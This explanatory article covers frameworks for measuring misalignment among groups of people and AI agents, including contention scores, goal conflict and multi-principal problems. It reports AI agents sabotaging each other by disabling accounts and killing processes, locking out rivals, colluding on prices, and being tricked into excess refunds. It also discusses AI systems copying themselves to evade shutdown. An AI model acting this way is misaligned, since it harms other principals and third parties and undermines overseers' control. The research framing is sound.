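# Measuring Misalignment Among Groups of People and AI Agents

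## What does it mean for a group of people and AI systems to be misaligned?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Researchers mostly use these terms for one AI system and the person it serves, or for one AI system and humanity as a whole. Since 2022, a small body of work has applied them to populations, meaning groups of people and AI systems whose members agree about some matters and disagree about others. In this work, misalignment is a property of the group as a whole and comes in degrees.

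*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a working parent who shops at a large retail chain through its mobile app. The app uses a recommender system, which is software that picks items to show each shopper. On an ordinary day, the parent orders groceries. The recommender shows the usual items and suggests meals to go with them, and the parent collects the bags by car a few hours later. This suits both the parent, who is short of time, and the shop, which gains a loyal customer.

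Then the parent opens the same app late one night, just after a major holiday. The recommender shows one clearance item after another, and the tired parent buys a pile of holiday goods that nobody in the house needs. The parent later returns them, having lost time and feeling guilty. The shop has paid for shipping without making a sale.

### Agents, principals and goals

An agent is a person or AI system that holds goals and acts on them. The parent and the recommender are both agents. The shop consists of many people, but Kierans and colleagues treat it as a single agent, as they would a corporation or a nation-state. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they admit that the boundary is not always clear. The recommender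 is a borderline case under that stricter usage. Its "goal" is the quantity its developers built it to maximise, which is the total amount of money in the basket at checkout.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The recommender's principal is the shop, but the parent using it may well assume that it works for its users. An agent can also have more than one principal. Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as principals of its AI model Claude. If the shop had built its app on Claude, the shop would be an operator and the parent an end user. In a simpler arrangement, each person has their own agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods for people in a market on the company's chat platform, and closed the deals without going back to those people for approval.

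Researchers use the words goal, preference and value in different ways. Kierans and colleagues define both goals and values as preferences over states of the world, so having a goal means preferring some outcomes to others. Social scientists make finer distinctions, which *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) explains for AI researchers. Values, such as equality, are broad priorities that a person holds across situations. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, and morals are judgments of right and wrong. In much of the AI literature, preferences are just ratings of one output over another, which researchers use as a proxy for values, norms and morals. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 and found that many don't clearly distinguish these terms. They advise against writing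 "human values" when a study has measured only preferences, unless the researchers can justify doing so.

When the parent taps "buy" on a discounted ornament at midnight, the purchase reveals a preference of that moment. Not wasting money is a goal, and thrift, if the parent cares about it generally, is a value. The difference matters because a recommender that learns only from purchases has no data on the parent's thrift. Spoken instructions also leave things out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", a request with unstated limits on size, budget and delivery time. An agent that takes the words literally can fulfil the request and still do something the buyer would never have wanted.

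Alignment usually means that an AI system acts as its principal intends or, more ambitiously, in line with human values. *Positive AI* (2023) traces the idea to the principal–agent problem in economics and law, the problem of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own. Its example is a car mechanic who recommends unnecessary repairs to increase the bill when the owner wants a cheap, sound job. Applied to AI, this means that a system must reliably pursue the goals of "its designers and users". That phrase is hard to apply to the shopping app, since its designers work for the shop and its users are customers.

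### Conflict, coordination failure and departure from a standard

When a group that includes AI systems produces a bad result, people may call the group misaligned for different reasons, three of which are worth distinguishing.

Agents are in goal conflict when they cannot all achieve their goals. The recommender's target tonight is to sell as much holiday stock as possible, but the parent has resolved to buy only what is on the list.

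In one experiment, Anthropic produced a case of this by telling three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. Each instruction was fine on its own, but the program could not end up in three languages at once. In every model the researchers tested, the copies soon mistook one another for saboteurs and began sabotaging each other, for example by disabling the others' accounts or running scripts that killed their processes.

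Coordination failure means agents want the same result but fail to achieve it. For example, a parent and a shop's staff both want the groceries in the parent's car by six, but an app directs the parent to the north entrance while the staff wait with the bags at the south one.

Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination. They point out that driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe, as long as everyone picks the same side. They tested a similar problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one to follow the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to follow the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to follow conflicting practices,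 the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur on real roads, but it shows that a shared goal does not prevent them. Missing information can also make agents with a shared goal fail. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose the better of two options, with the decisive facts divided among them. Groups of the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

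A group departs from a standard when its behaviour breaks a rule or specification that comes from outside the group. For example, the parent's teenage son orders beer through the app, and the recommender suggests crisps to go with it. The son is pleased, the shop makes a sale and the basket total goes up, but the transaction is illegal.

For AI models, the standard is often a behaviour specification, a developer's published statement of how its model should act. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, define misalignment as deviation from that document. They say they are not measuring whether the behaviour is ethical in any broader sense.

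Whether a disagreement is a goal conflict or a departure from a standard depends on whom one counts as a member of the group. A specification expresses the goals of the developer who wrote it, and a law expresses the goals of a legislature. If the developer or the legislature joins the population, a departure from the standard becomes a goal conflict with one more member. Collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as cooperation in settings, such as markets, where outsiders want the agents to compete, is an example. Anthropic put between three and eight AI sellers into a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel between them, the sellers had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public listings board and matched prices to the penny. The sellers get along very well with one another, so the conflict appears only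 when the buyers are also counted as members.

Different failures also call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that technical fixes such as common communication standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion result from the agents' goals, which better communication does not change. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

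The experiment with the three programming languages gives this prediction mixed support. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to cooperate are separate. The truces count against the stronger claim in *Institutional AI* that, under certain conditions, agents will "inevitably" drift into misaligned behaviour when it benefits them. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents worked out that the others had contradictory instructions, cleaned up their own malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

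### Aligned with whom, and on what?

The question "Is the recommender aligned?" is incomplete. In an earlier version of the same work, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2023) add the missing terms by asking "aligned with whom, and on what?"

The "on what" is a problem area, one matter on which agents may hold goals. Groceries are one problem area and household items are another. Kierans and colleagues give the three agents roughly these goals:

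| Agent | Groceries | Household items |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Convenience at a low price | No money wasted on impulse purchases, no junk in the house before a move |
| Shop | Higher net profit per store than last quarter, with customers still satisfied | Higher net profit online and quick clearance of holiday stock, with customers still satisfied |
| Recommender | Largest total at checkout | Clearance of stock and largest total at checkout |

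The grocery goals differ in wording, but one weekly order can satisfy all of them. On household items, the parent's goal conflicts with those of both the shop and the recommender. The recommender's goal also conflicts with the shop's because its target doesn't account for returns. The boxes that came back counted as a success for the recommender but were a loss for everyone else. The parent and the shop are therefore aligned on groceries and misaligned on household items, so a single verdict can't describe the pair.

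Some of this misalignment looks avoidable. The shop wants profit after refunds and customers who return, and neither aim requires selling unwanted ornaments to tired people. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022), who first presented the example, suggested that a better recommender would predict which items would be refunded and leave them out. They also listed as an open question whether a measure can tell goals that merely clash in practice from goals that nobody could ever satisfy together.

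An AI system can be aligned with some people and misaligned with others. The same presentation mentions a customer who tricks a shop's chatbot into refunding too much money. The chatbot is then aligned with the customer and misaligned with the company that deployed it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that the AI behind social media is already misaligned with humanity, citing among other things the spread of disinformation. Kierans and colleagues find the argument convincing but too coarse. Russian propagandists who profit from Facebook's algorithms might consider themselves well aligned with those algorithms, and so might shareholders, as far as the company's value is concerned. Americans on the political right may call the system misaligned because they think it suppresses free speech, while those on the left may do so because they think it amplifies disinformation.

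Defining problem areas takes judgment. Kierans and colleagues describe them as sets of related conditions of the world, and concede that the conditions are easy to group by intuition but hard to group rigorously. An analyst who put groceries and ornaments together under "shopping" would miss the pattern in the example. Choosing the population requires the same care, but Dönmez and Falenska found that many of the papers in their review do not properly define whose judgments the AI system should match. They recommend that authors state what they are aligning, to what, and for whom.

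### Where the population approach comes from

The idea of measuring misalignment in a population grew out of research on controversy. In 2017 Myungha Jang, Shiri Dori-Hacohen and James Allan published a model of contention, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population hold conflicting stances on a topic. The model measures how controversial a topic is within a particular population. Britain's departure from the European Union, for instance, was extremely contentious among British voters overall, but contention varied widely by region.

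In February 2022, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen proposed applying this model to alignment, at an AI safety workshop held alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They replaced people with agents, which could be human or artificial, topics with problem areas, and stances with goals. Their examples already included the shopping app. Later that year they presented a short paper at a machine learning safety workshop (Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), in which they left "more thorough verification for future work". The 2023 version went to another workshop.

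The 2024 preprint, which added Avijit Ghosh as an author, accounted for how much each agent cares about each problem area. It also covered three cases: the shopping app, the moderation of an online forum, and a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) published the work in the AAAI proceedings that April, with simulations and two case studies. The published version is subtitled *Towards a Sociotechnical Understanding of Alignment*, where "sociotechnical" means treating a technology together with the people, roles, rules and institutions around it.

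## Why is it not enough to align one AI with one person, or with humanity?

Alignment is usually described as a relation between one AI system and one person, or humanity treated as one person. This is the single-agent framing. In a well-known version, Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. A is still aligned in this sense because it was trying to get what H wanted, and knowing H's tastes better would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

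On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described intent alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, and a few sentences later as an AI trying to do what "we" want. The definition is fairly clear for one operator but less clear for several. Critics of the single-agent framing think this change in wording, though natural in conversation, matters a lot. They argue that the people included in "we" disagree, that an AI system affects many people besides its operator, and that systems which each serve someone well can still produce a bad result together.

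### People disagree

The argument from disagreement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system can be aligned with humanity only if people share values that are specific enough to guide its behaviour.
2. People do not share such values.
3. Therefore, no AI system can be aligned with humanity.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) defends the second premise. As the number of people grows, the set of preferences they all share shrinks rapidly, until almost nothing is left except ideas like justice and welfare, which are too abstract to serve as objectives for a machine.

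Common ground can disappear quickly as a group grows. Suppose a shopping app could follow any of ten policies, and each customer rejects one at random and accepts the other nine. On average, two customers will both accept about eight policies, and twenty customers will all accept only about one. A group of fifty will usually have no policy that everyone accepts, even though each customer accepts nine of the ten. But real disagreement isn't random. If all the customers reject the same policy, the other nine are still acceptable to everyone, so how quickly common ground disappears is an empirical question.

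The first premise is easier to dispute, because a vote or an average can give a system a target even when people disagree. Developers already do something like this when they train models on many people's ratings of outputs. LaCroix objects that the usual method fits the model to average preferences and so erases legitimate differences, but other methods preserve them. In jury learning, for example, researchers model several evaluators separately without merging their judgments. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that people could agree on a fair procedure for setting a system's objectives without agreeing on the objectives themselves. LaCroix replies that people with more power and expertise would still have more influence over the procedure, and that a fair procedure can still produce a badly specified objective.

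The argument still supports a weaker conclusion. A system can follow a collective decision, but people who voted against that decision may still want the system to do something else, and calling the system "aligned with humanity" hides that disagreement.

One important exception is that nearly everyone would agree a world in which humans cannot survive is a bad outcome, as Andrew Critch and David Krueger point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They suggest that when many people have a stake in a system, "misalignment" may be a more useful concept than "alignment", since people can agree on what to avoid without agreeing on what to pursue. They call an extremely powerful system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. This standard avoids most disagreements about values, but we can't use it to distinguish a good shopping app from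 a bad one.

### One system affects many people

An AI system can have several principals and also affects third parties, so, like the shopping app, it can serve one party while working against another. This argument rests mainly on the concept of alignment. A system has to be aligned with someone, just as a taller person has to be taller than someone. Evidence is needed to show how often the parties' interests differ, and how badly.

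LaCroix generalizes this point, arguing that misalignment can arise along three axes: objectives, information and principals. The main example is predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there.

The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what people want from it. Police departments say they want less crime, but developers can't train a model on crimes that haven't happened yet, so they use records of past arrests. These records reflect where the police were more than where crime occurred. The model sends more patrols to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new arrests go into the training data for the next model.

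The information axis concerns what people can find out about the system, and LaCroix takes three problems here from economics. In moral hazard, a principal can't observe whether the agent is doing its job. In adverse selection, the principal doesn't know enough about the agent's abilities before hiring it. In non-verifiability, an outsider, such as a court or regulator, can't check what happened. In the policing case, residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood can't inspect the model and have little chance of correcting it.

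The principals axis concerns whose interests count. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to include anyone the system affects. "Shareholders" here means those who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders" means those it affects, although the two groups overlap. They may disagree about the same system, as when a police department is happy with software that residents hate.

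Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. Even with perfect crime data and a fully open model, residents could want fewer patrols than the department does. Sometimes progress on one axis makes another worse. For instance, if a developer consults more groups, the system's objective becomes harder to write down.

LaCroix also proposes a scaling hypothesis, under which alignment gets harder as systems become more general, as organisations deploy them more widely and as they affect more varied groups of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the contrasting case because it has a narrow task and few direct stakeholders. The hypothesis is plausible, but AlphaFold is weak evidence for it, because its developers could also check its predictions against protein structures already determined in the laboratory. Its success might have more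 to do with having checkable answers than with having few stakeholders.

LaCroix claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment, even in principle. Measuring the gap between a system's objective and people's true objective would require writing down the true objective, and anyone who could do that could close the gap by giving the system that objective.

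LaCroix's argument is a good one against a perfect measure, but a rough measure can still be useful. The parent who bought holiday ornaments at midnight couldn't fully explain what makes a purchase good, but could tell that this one was bad, and the shop could count the returned boxes. The argument is also about the gap between a system and a true objective. A researcher comparing two people's goals needs to know what those goals are, but doesn't need a true objective.

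### Aligned systems can produce a bad result together

Even if every AI system did exactly what its principal wanted, the interactions between the systems could produce an outcome that none of the principals wanted. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day, but patients are in danger if all the doctors take the same day off.

A single counterexample like the hospital is enough to show that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often AI systems fail in this way. For evidence on that, Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms belonging to competing firms contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. Experiments on teams of AI agents, such as those by Shen and colleagues, have begun to provide more direct evidence.

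Small risks can also add up. In a later post that rates areas of AI research, Critch imagines a million AI operations, each with some chance of causing a catastrophe. If each is safe with probability *p* and they fail independently, the probability that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of one million. For that to reach even 55%, *p* must be about 99.99994%. If *p* is 99.9999%, it falls to about 37%. This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If the operations all run on copies of one model that either fail together or not at all, a million of them are as safe as one.

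Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, look at what can go wrong when agents work for different principals. After an earthquake, AI agents for a humanitarian NGO, two national governments and a commercial logistics company have to arrange the delivery of medical aid. They have little time, and they must negotiate airspace permissions, routes and the division of supplies. Carichon and colleagues separate three kinds of alignment in this situation:

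- Objective alignment: the agents' goals fit together well enough to complete the task. All four want to deliver the aid, but they also have secondary goals such as profit, publicity and political leverage.
- Human value alignment: the agents protect human life, act openly, respect international law and distribute aid without bias.
- Preferential alignment: the agents act on what their own principals want. The NGO wants aid to go where the need is greatest, the governments want their own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down and fulfil its contracts.

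An agreement can succeed on one of these and fail on another. If the agents send everything to two cities with working airports, one in each country, the supplies arrive on time, each government helps its own citizens, and the company saves money. But a mountain village with most of the serious injuries gets nothing. The agents have completed their task and satisfied three of the four principals, but people have died who might have survived under a different plan.

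Carichon and colleagues want agents to achieve "holistic alignment", which means completing their shared task while respecting the variety of people's values and preferences and protecting human well-being. This describes a good outcome more than a way to reach one. The researchers acknowledge that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone, and recommend Pareto-optimal plans, in which no party can do better unless another does worse. This standard rules out waste but still allows very unequal plans. If one government cares only about its own citizens and can use every box of medicine, a plan that gives it every box is Pareto-optimal. Carichon and colleagues therefore call for metrics to guide the choice among Pareto-optimal plans.

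The aid example is hypothetical, and most of the supporting evidence comes from research on people. Carichon and colleagues draw on studies of groupthink, where people conform too much and make bad decisions, and of diffusion of responsibility, where nobody in a group feels responsible for acting. They also cite an experiment in which AI pricing agents set prices above competitive levels on their own. That experiment supports their warning about collusion, but their claims about groupthink need evidence from AI agents, which researchers have since begun to collect in conformity experiments. AI agents may behave differently in groups than people do, and Carichon and colleagues note that agents lack emotions and can't bear legal responsibility.

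### What each added person or AI system makes harder

Critch and Krueger sort arrangements by how many humans and how many AI systems they involve. They prefer the term "delegation", in which people hand a task to AI systems, because they find it unclear what alignment with several people would mean. They also find it unclear whether a set of AI systems counts as aligned when each system serves its own principal or only when their combined effect is good.

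In their account, people can delegate successfully only if they understand the system, can tell it what to do, and can regain control if something goes wrong. Each added party makes this harder.

| Humans | AI systems | What people have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Understanding, instructing and stopping a single system |
| One | Many | Dividing up the work, predicting the combined behaviour, stopping all the systems safely |
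| Many | One | Disagreements about what the system should do and who may stop it |
| Many | Many | All of the above, plus systems that belong to someone else |

An organisation can count as one human in this scheme if it is united enough to act like one person. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell whether an organisation is that united.

Switching off several AI systems is more complicated than switching off one. A system might send a copy of its code to another system before shutting down. Most of the systems might also stop while a few carry on, which can be worse than if none had stopped. Critch and Krueger compare such a partial shutdown to pilots who keep taking off while air traffic controllers are on strike.

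When several people share one system, they may disagree about facts as well as goals. They also need to discuss the system in private, because a committee member who suspects that it is misaligned might be afraid to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder. But the system may need to model how the committee makes decisions in order to carry out vague instructions from the committee well. Critch and Krueger recommend research on both private discussion and this kind of modeling, and admit that the two aims conflict. Shutdown rules involve a similar trade-off, since one person can block a shutdown that requires everyone's consent, but if any member can order it alone, one person can use it as a threat.

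Self-driving cars are an example of many people with many systems. When two such cars meet, at least four parties are involved, the two cars and a passenger in each. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough that people keep buying that brand, while also respecting the other car. Across a city, the cars must avoid creating traffic jams that no single car could prevent. People may also want to check how other people's systems work, while the owners want to keep them private. An owner could also modify a car to ignore the rules the others follow.

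Critch and Krueger expect that arrangements with one human and one powerful AI system will not last, which they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may fall out over how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Unlike the hospital argument, the thesis is a prediction about incentives, so events could prove it wrong. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which many people each had an AI agent to trade for them, is a small example of the arrangements they expect, with many people and many AI systems.

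### Does aligning one AI with its operator come first?

Christiano's definition deliberately leaves out most of these problems. It separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. Christiano thinks many of the problems a broader definition would include are much less urgent and will probably need completely different techniques. He also concedes that the narrow definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

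One can extend this reasoning to conflicts between people, which are much older than AI and which people already handle through contracts, courts and elections. An AI system that does what its operator wants can take part in those institutions on the operator's behalf. But if a system pursues a goal that nobody holds, there is no one behind it to bargain with or vote out, and its operator may not be able to correct it. On this view, researchers should solve intent alignment first and leave the remaining conflicts to ordinary politics.

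Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic position along these lines. In its favour, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned CFCs. Governments signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Another example is the community of engineers who set the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy.

The dispute is less about whether to align one AI with one person than about whether doing so is enough, and whether work on problems involving more people or AIs can wait. Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and expect more complex arrangements to fail without it. Critch's later post also describes work on one human and one AI as a good first step. The post rates research areas by how much they help prevent AI catastrophes on the scale of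 human extinction, though Critch calls the ratings entirely subjective. Research on how AI models work internally, which Critch classes as work on one human and one AI, gets 8 out of 10. Preference learning, which is closer to what many people mean by alignment, gets only 1.

Critch and Krueger argue that waiting is risky because solving the first problem could make the others worse. Suppose a company finds a reliable way to make an AI do what its operator wants. It sells the system to many customers with different interests, and the systems begin to interact before anyone has studied the effects. Competing developers may also be more willing to release powerful systems early because they feel confident they can control them.

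Aligning each AI with its own principal can also worsen existing conflicts. In Anthropic's simulated market, the AI sellers followed their instructions to maximise profit, and fixed prices at the buyers' expense. Making the AI sellers more faithful to their principals would not have helped the buyers. In the earthquake example, an agent that serves its government more faithfully may push harder to put that country's citizens first.

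But more faithful agents could also make conflicts easier to settle. If both governments could rely on their agents to keep to an agreed division of supplies, each would have more reason to believe the other's promises. The effect probably depends on what the principals want and what rules they negotiate under. Critch and Krueger show that solving intent alignment could do harm, but not that it will do more harm than good.

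The historical cases don't settle the matter either. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can cooperate on a dangerous technology if they have years to do it, but trading algorithms can cause trouble in a single day. Critch and Krueger ask what would happen if, ten years from now, half of all people could think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase, and institutions designed for slower people might not keep up.

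Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it is wise to study arrangements of many people and many AI systems before the world needs the results. They don't predict whether existing institutions will cope, so someone who expects them to could still accept the research as a precaution. To find out whether that expectation is right, researchers would have to observe whether conflicts between principals grow or shrink as their agents become more faithful, which requires a way to compare the amount of conflict in different groups.

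## How can the misalignment of a group be turned into a number?

One can compare conflict in two groups by drawing random pairs of members from each group and seeing how often the members of a pair disagree. The misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues builds on this idea, as does contention, the older measure they adapted. Contention's inventors had already tried it on polls, votes and tweets.

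### Contention

Many scientists insist that "there is no controversy" about evolution or climate change, while much of the public still argues about both. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) argues that these observations are compatible because they describe different populations.

In the model, each person in the population holds one stance on the topic or none. Any two different stances conflict. People with no stance, either because they have never heard of the topic or because they have heard of it but have no opinion, don't conflict with anyone. The measure starts from the probability that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances.

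Suppose a town is considering closing a street to cars. Of ten residents, five are in favour, three are against, and two have no opinion. If someone picks a resident at random, then picks again from all ten, the chance of picking a supporter and then an opponent is 5/10 × 3/10, or 0.15. The reverse order is just as likely, so the chance of a conflicting pair is 0.30.

In general, let g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on be the numbers of people holding each stance, and let *n* be the size of the whole population, including people with no stance. The probability of a conflicting pair is then

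2 × (g₁g₂ + g₁g₃ + g₂g₃ + …) / n²

with one product in the brackets for every pair of stances. Putting the first slip back means that the same person can come up twice. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues allow this to keep the formula simple, and in a large population it hardly matters.

This probability can't reach 1. If the residents split five against five, half of all draws would still produce two people on the same side. With *k* stances, the highest possible value is (k − 1)/k, which occurs when everyone has a stance and all the camps are the same size. That is 1/2 for two stances and 2/3 for three. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum so that contention ranges from 0 to 1 for every topic. In the town, 0.30 divided by 0.50 gives a contention of 0.60.

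After this step, contention no longer equals the probability that a random pair disagrees. A score of 1 means that half of all random pairs disagree on a yes-or-no question, but two thirds disagree when a group is split evenly among three stances. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation makes it harder to compare topics with different numbers of stances.

When everyone holds one of two stances, *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses a shortcut, multiplying the two shares of the population together and then by four.

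### Polls, votes and tweets

In Britain's 2016 referendum, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union. Contention among voters was therefore 4 × 0.519 × 0.481, which rounds to 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, contention was 0.16.

Contention rises quickly even when the minority is small. On iSideWith, a website that matches users to political candidates, the least contentious of 52 questions was whether the federal government should continue to protect national parks. Its score of 0.26 corresponds to a split of only about 93% to 7%. An online poll about "The Dress", a photograph of a dress that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold, had a contention of 0.88, which corresponds to a split of roughly two to one.

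The contention score depends on who is counted in the population. For the 2016 US presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues report a contention of 0.89 between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Among only those two candidates' voters, the score would be almost exactly 1, because the candidates finished about two percentage points apart. The reported figure fits if people who voted for other candidates are also counted, but as having no stance. Clinton won 48.2% of the vote and Trump 46.1%, and 4 × 0.482 × 0.461 is 0.89.

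An estimated 41.1% of eligible voters did not vote. If they are also included in the population, as people with no stance, two randomly chosen people can conflict only if both voted. The chance of that is 0.589 × 0.589, or about 0.35, and multiplying it by 0.89 gives a contention of 0.31. Because the share of people with a stance is squared, halving it while keeping the split between them the same cuts contention to a quarter. The assumption that non-voters had no stance is also debatable, since some of them surely had strong feelings about the candidates and stayed home for other reasons.

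The contention score also depends on which stances are included. Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when only votes for Trump and Clinton were counted, but the highest when third-party candidates were included, because one of them, Evan McMullin, won 21.3% of the vote there.

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used 2014 Pew Research Center surveys of 2,002 American adults and about 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Of the scientists, 98% said that living things had evolved over time. Of the adults, 31% said that living things had existed in their present form since the beginning. If everyone else in each group took the opposite view, contention about evolution was about 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the adults. Climate change and the use of animals in research also divided the adults much more than the scientists.

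On some other topics, such as offshore drilling and fracking, the two groups had similar levels of contention. They may still have disagreed with each other, since a group that is 70% in favour has the same contention as one that is 70% against. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues point out that two groups can each have no contention internally but a great deal when combined. If ten people in one town all favour the street closure and ten people in the next town all oppose it, each town scores 0, but the two together score 1.

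Contention also does not measure the direction in which opinion is changing. In Gallup polls, fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana in the early 1970s, and contention was low. Contention rose as support grew, peaked when support passed 50% around 2012, and then began to fall even though support was still growing.

The researchers also collected nearly 100 million tweets. They assigned a stance only to tweets with an explicit hashtag, such as one calling for Britain to leave the EU, and treated the rest of each day's sample as having no stance. Among tweets with a stance on the US election, contention was high throughout. With the other tweets included, it was low on most days and peaked around the presidential debates, the release of a tape of Trump's remarks about women and, above all, election day. A larger share of tweets about the election would have been enough to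 produce these peaks, even if the people tweeting about it had not become more divided.

These results match what most people would say about well-known disputes, but that is weak support for the measure, because the scores are calculated directly from the poll and vote shares. A tougher test is whether contention can predict someone else's judgement of what is controversial. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan tried this on Wikipedia in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, the conference paper on the model. They estimated conflict between pairs of editors, ranked articles by contention, and compared the ranking with lists that included 1,551 controversial articles. A controversial article ranked above an uncontroversial one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing method based on editing patterns did equally well.

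They also tried combining contention with importance, which they defined as the share of a population that a topic affects. They did this because the dress divided people about as sharply as the American election did, even though the answer affected almost nobody's life. Multiplying contention by importance raised the figure for Wikipedia slightly, from 64.9% to 66.0%. In that test, importance was the share of all Wikipedia editors who had worked on the article, so it was a poor measure of how much any one editor cared.

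Rystrøm later used contention to audit Delphi, a language model trained on crowdsourced ethical judgments. Rystrøm asked Delphi social questions from iSideWith and found no relation between the model's certainty and how much a question divided Americans. One might expect a model that reflected American opinion to be less certain on more divisive questions, but Delphi was usually confident on these too. Its answers were about 11 percentage points closer to those of Democrats than to those of users overall, and about 14 points further from those of Republicans. This audit compared Delphi with a population of people, whereas Kierans and colleagues included AI systems in the population itself.

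### From stances to goals

Someone who wants to calculate a misalignment score first has to choose a population of agents and a list of problem areas. The calculation then needs three kinds of information:

- the goal that each agent holds in each problem area
- a conflict value for each pair of goals in the same area
- an importance weight for each agent in each area

Kierans and colleagues allow an agent at most one goal per area, so an analyst must reduce several aims in an area to one. An agent with no goal in an area gets a placeholder called the null goal, which works like having no stance and conflicts with nothing.

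A conflict value is 0 if two agents' goals are the same or fully compatible, and 1 if they are mutually exclusive. Kierans and colleagues define the value as the probability that the goals are incompatible, but they also describe it as a degree of conflict. The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but a value of 0.5 could mean either an even chance that only one of the goals can succeed, or that both can partly succeed while getting in each other's way.

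An importance weight runs from 0, for an agent that doesn't care about the area at all, to 1, for one that cares as much as possible. To combine the weights of two agents, Kierans and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If c is the conflict value between the two goals, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, the contribution of the pair is

c × √(w₁w₂)

The geometric mean gives a pair with weights of 1 and 0 a combined weight of 0, so a passionate agent is not in conflict with someone who doesn't care. With an ordinary average, the combined weight would be 0.5, and the two would be in conflict. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5. When the weights are equal, both methods give the same result.

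The score for a problem area is the average contribution of all pairs of agents. The overall score is the average of the area scores, with each area counting equally. An agent's weights don't have to add up to 1. Kierans and colleagues tried requiring this, but the scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities. This happened because an agent that cares deeply about all ten of ten areas, for example, could give them an average weight of only 0.1.

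| | Contention | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the population | People | People and AI agents |
| What each member holds | One stance on a topic, or none | One goal in a problem area, or none |
| Conflict between different stances or goals | Always 1 for polls and votes | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Importance | Left out, or one figure for the whole population | A weight for each agent in each area |
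| Drawing a pair | The same person can come up twice | Always two different agents |
| Normalisation | Division by (k − 1)/k | None |
| Several topics or areas | A separate figure for each | An average over all of them |

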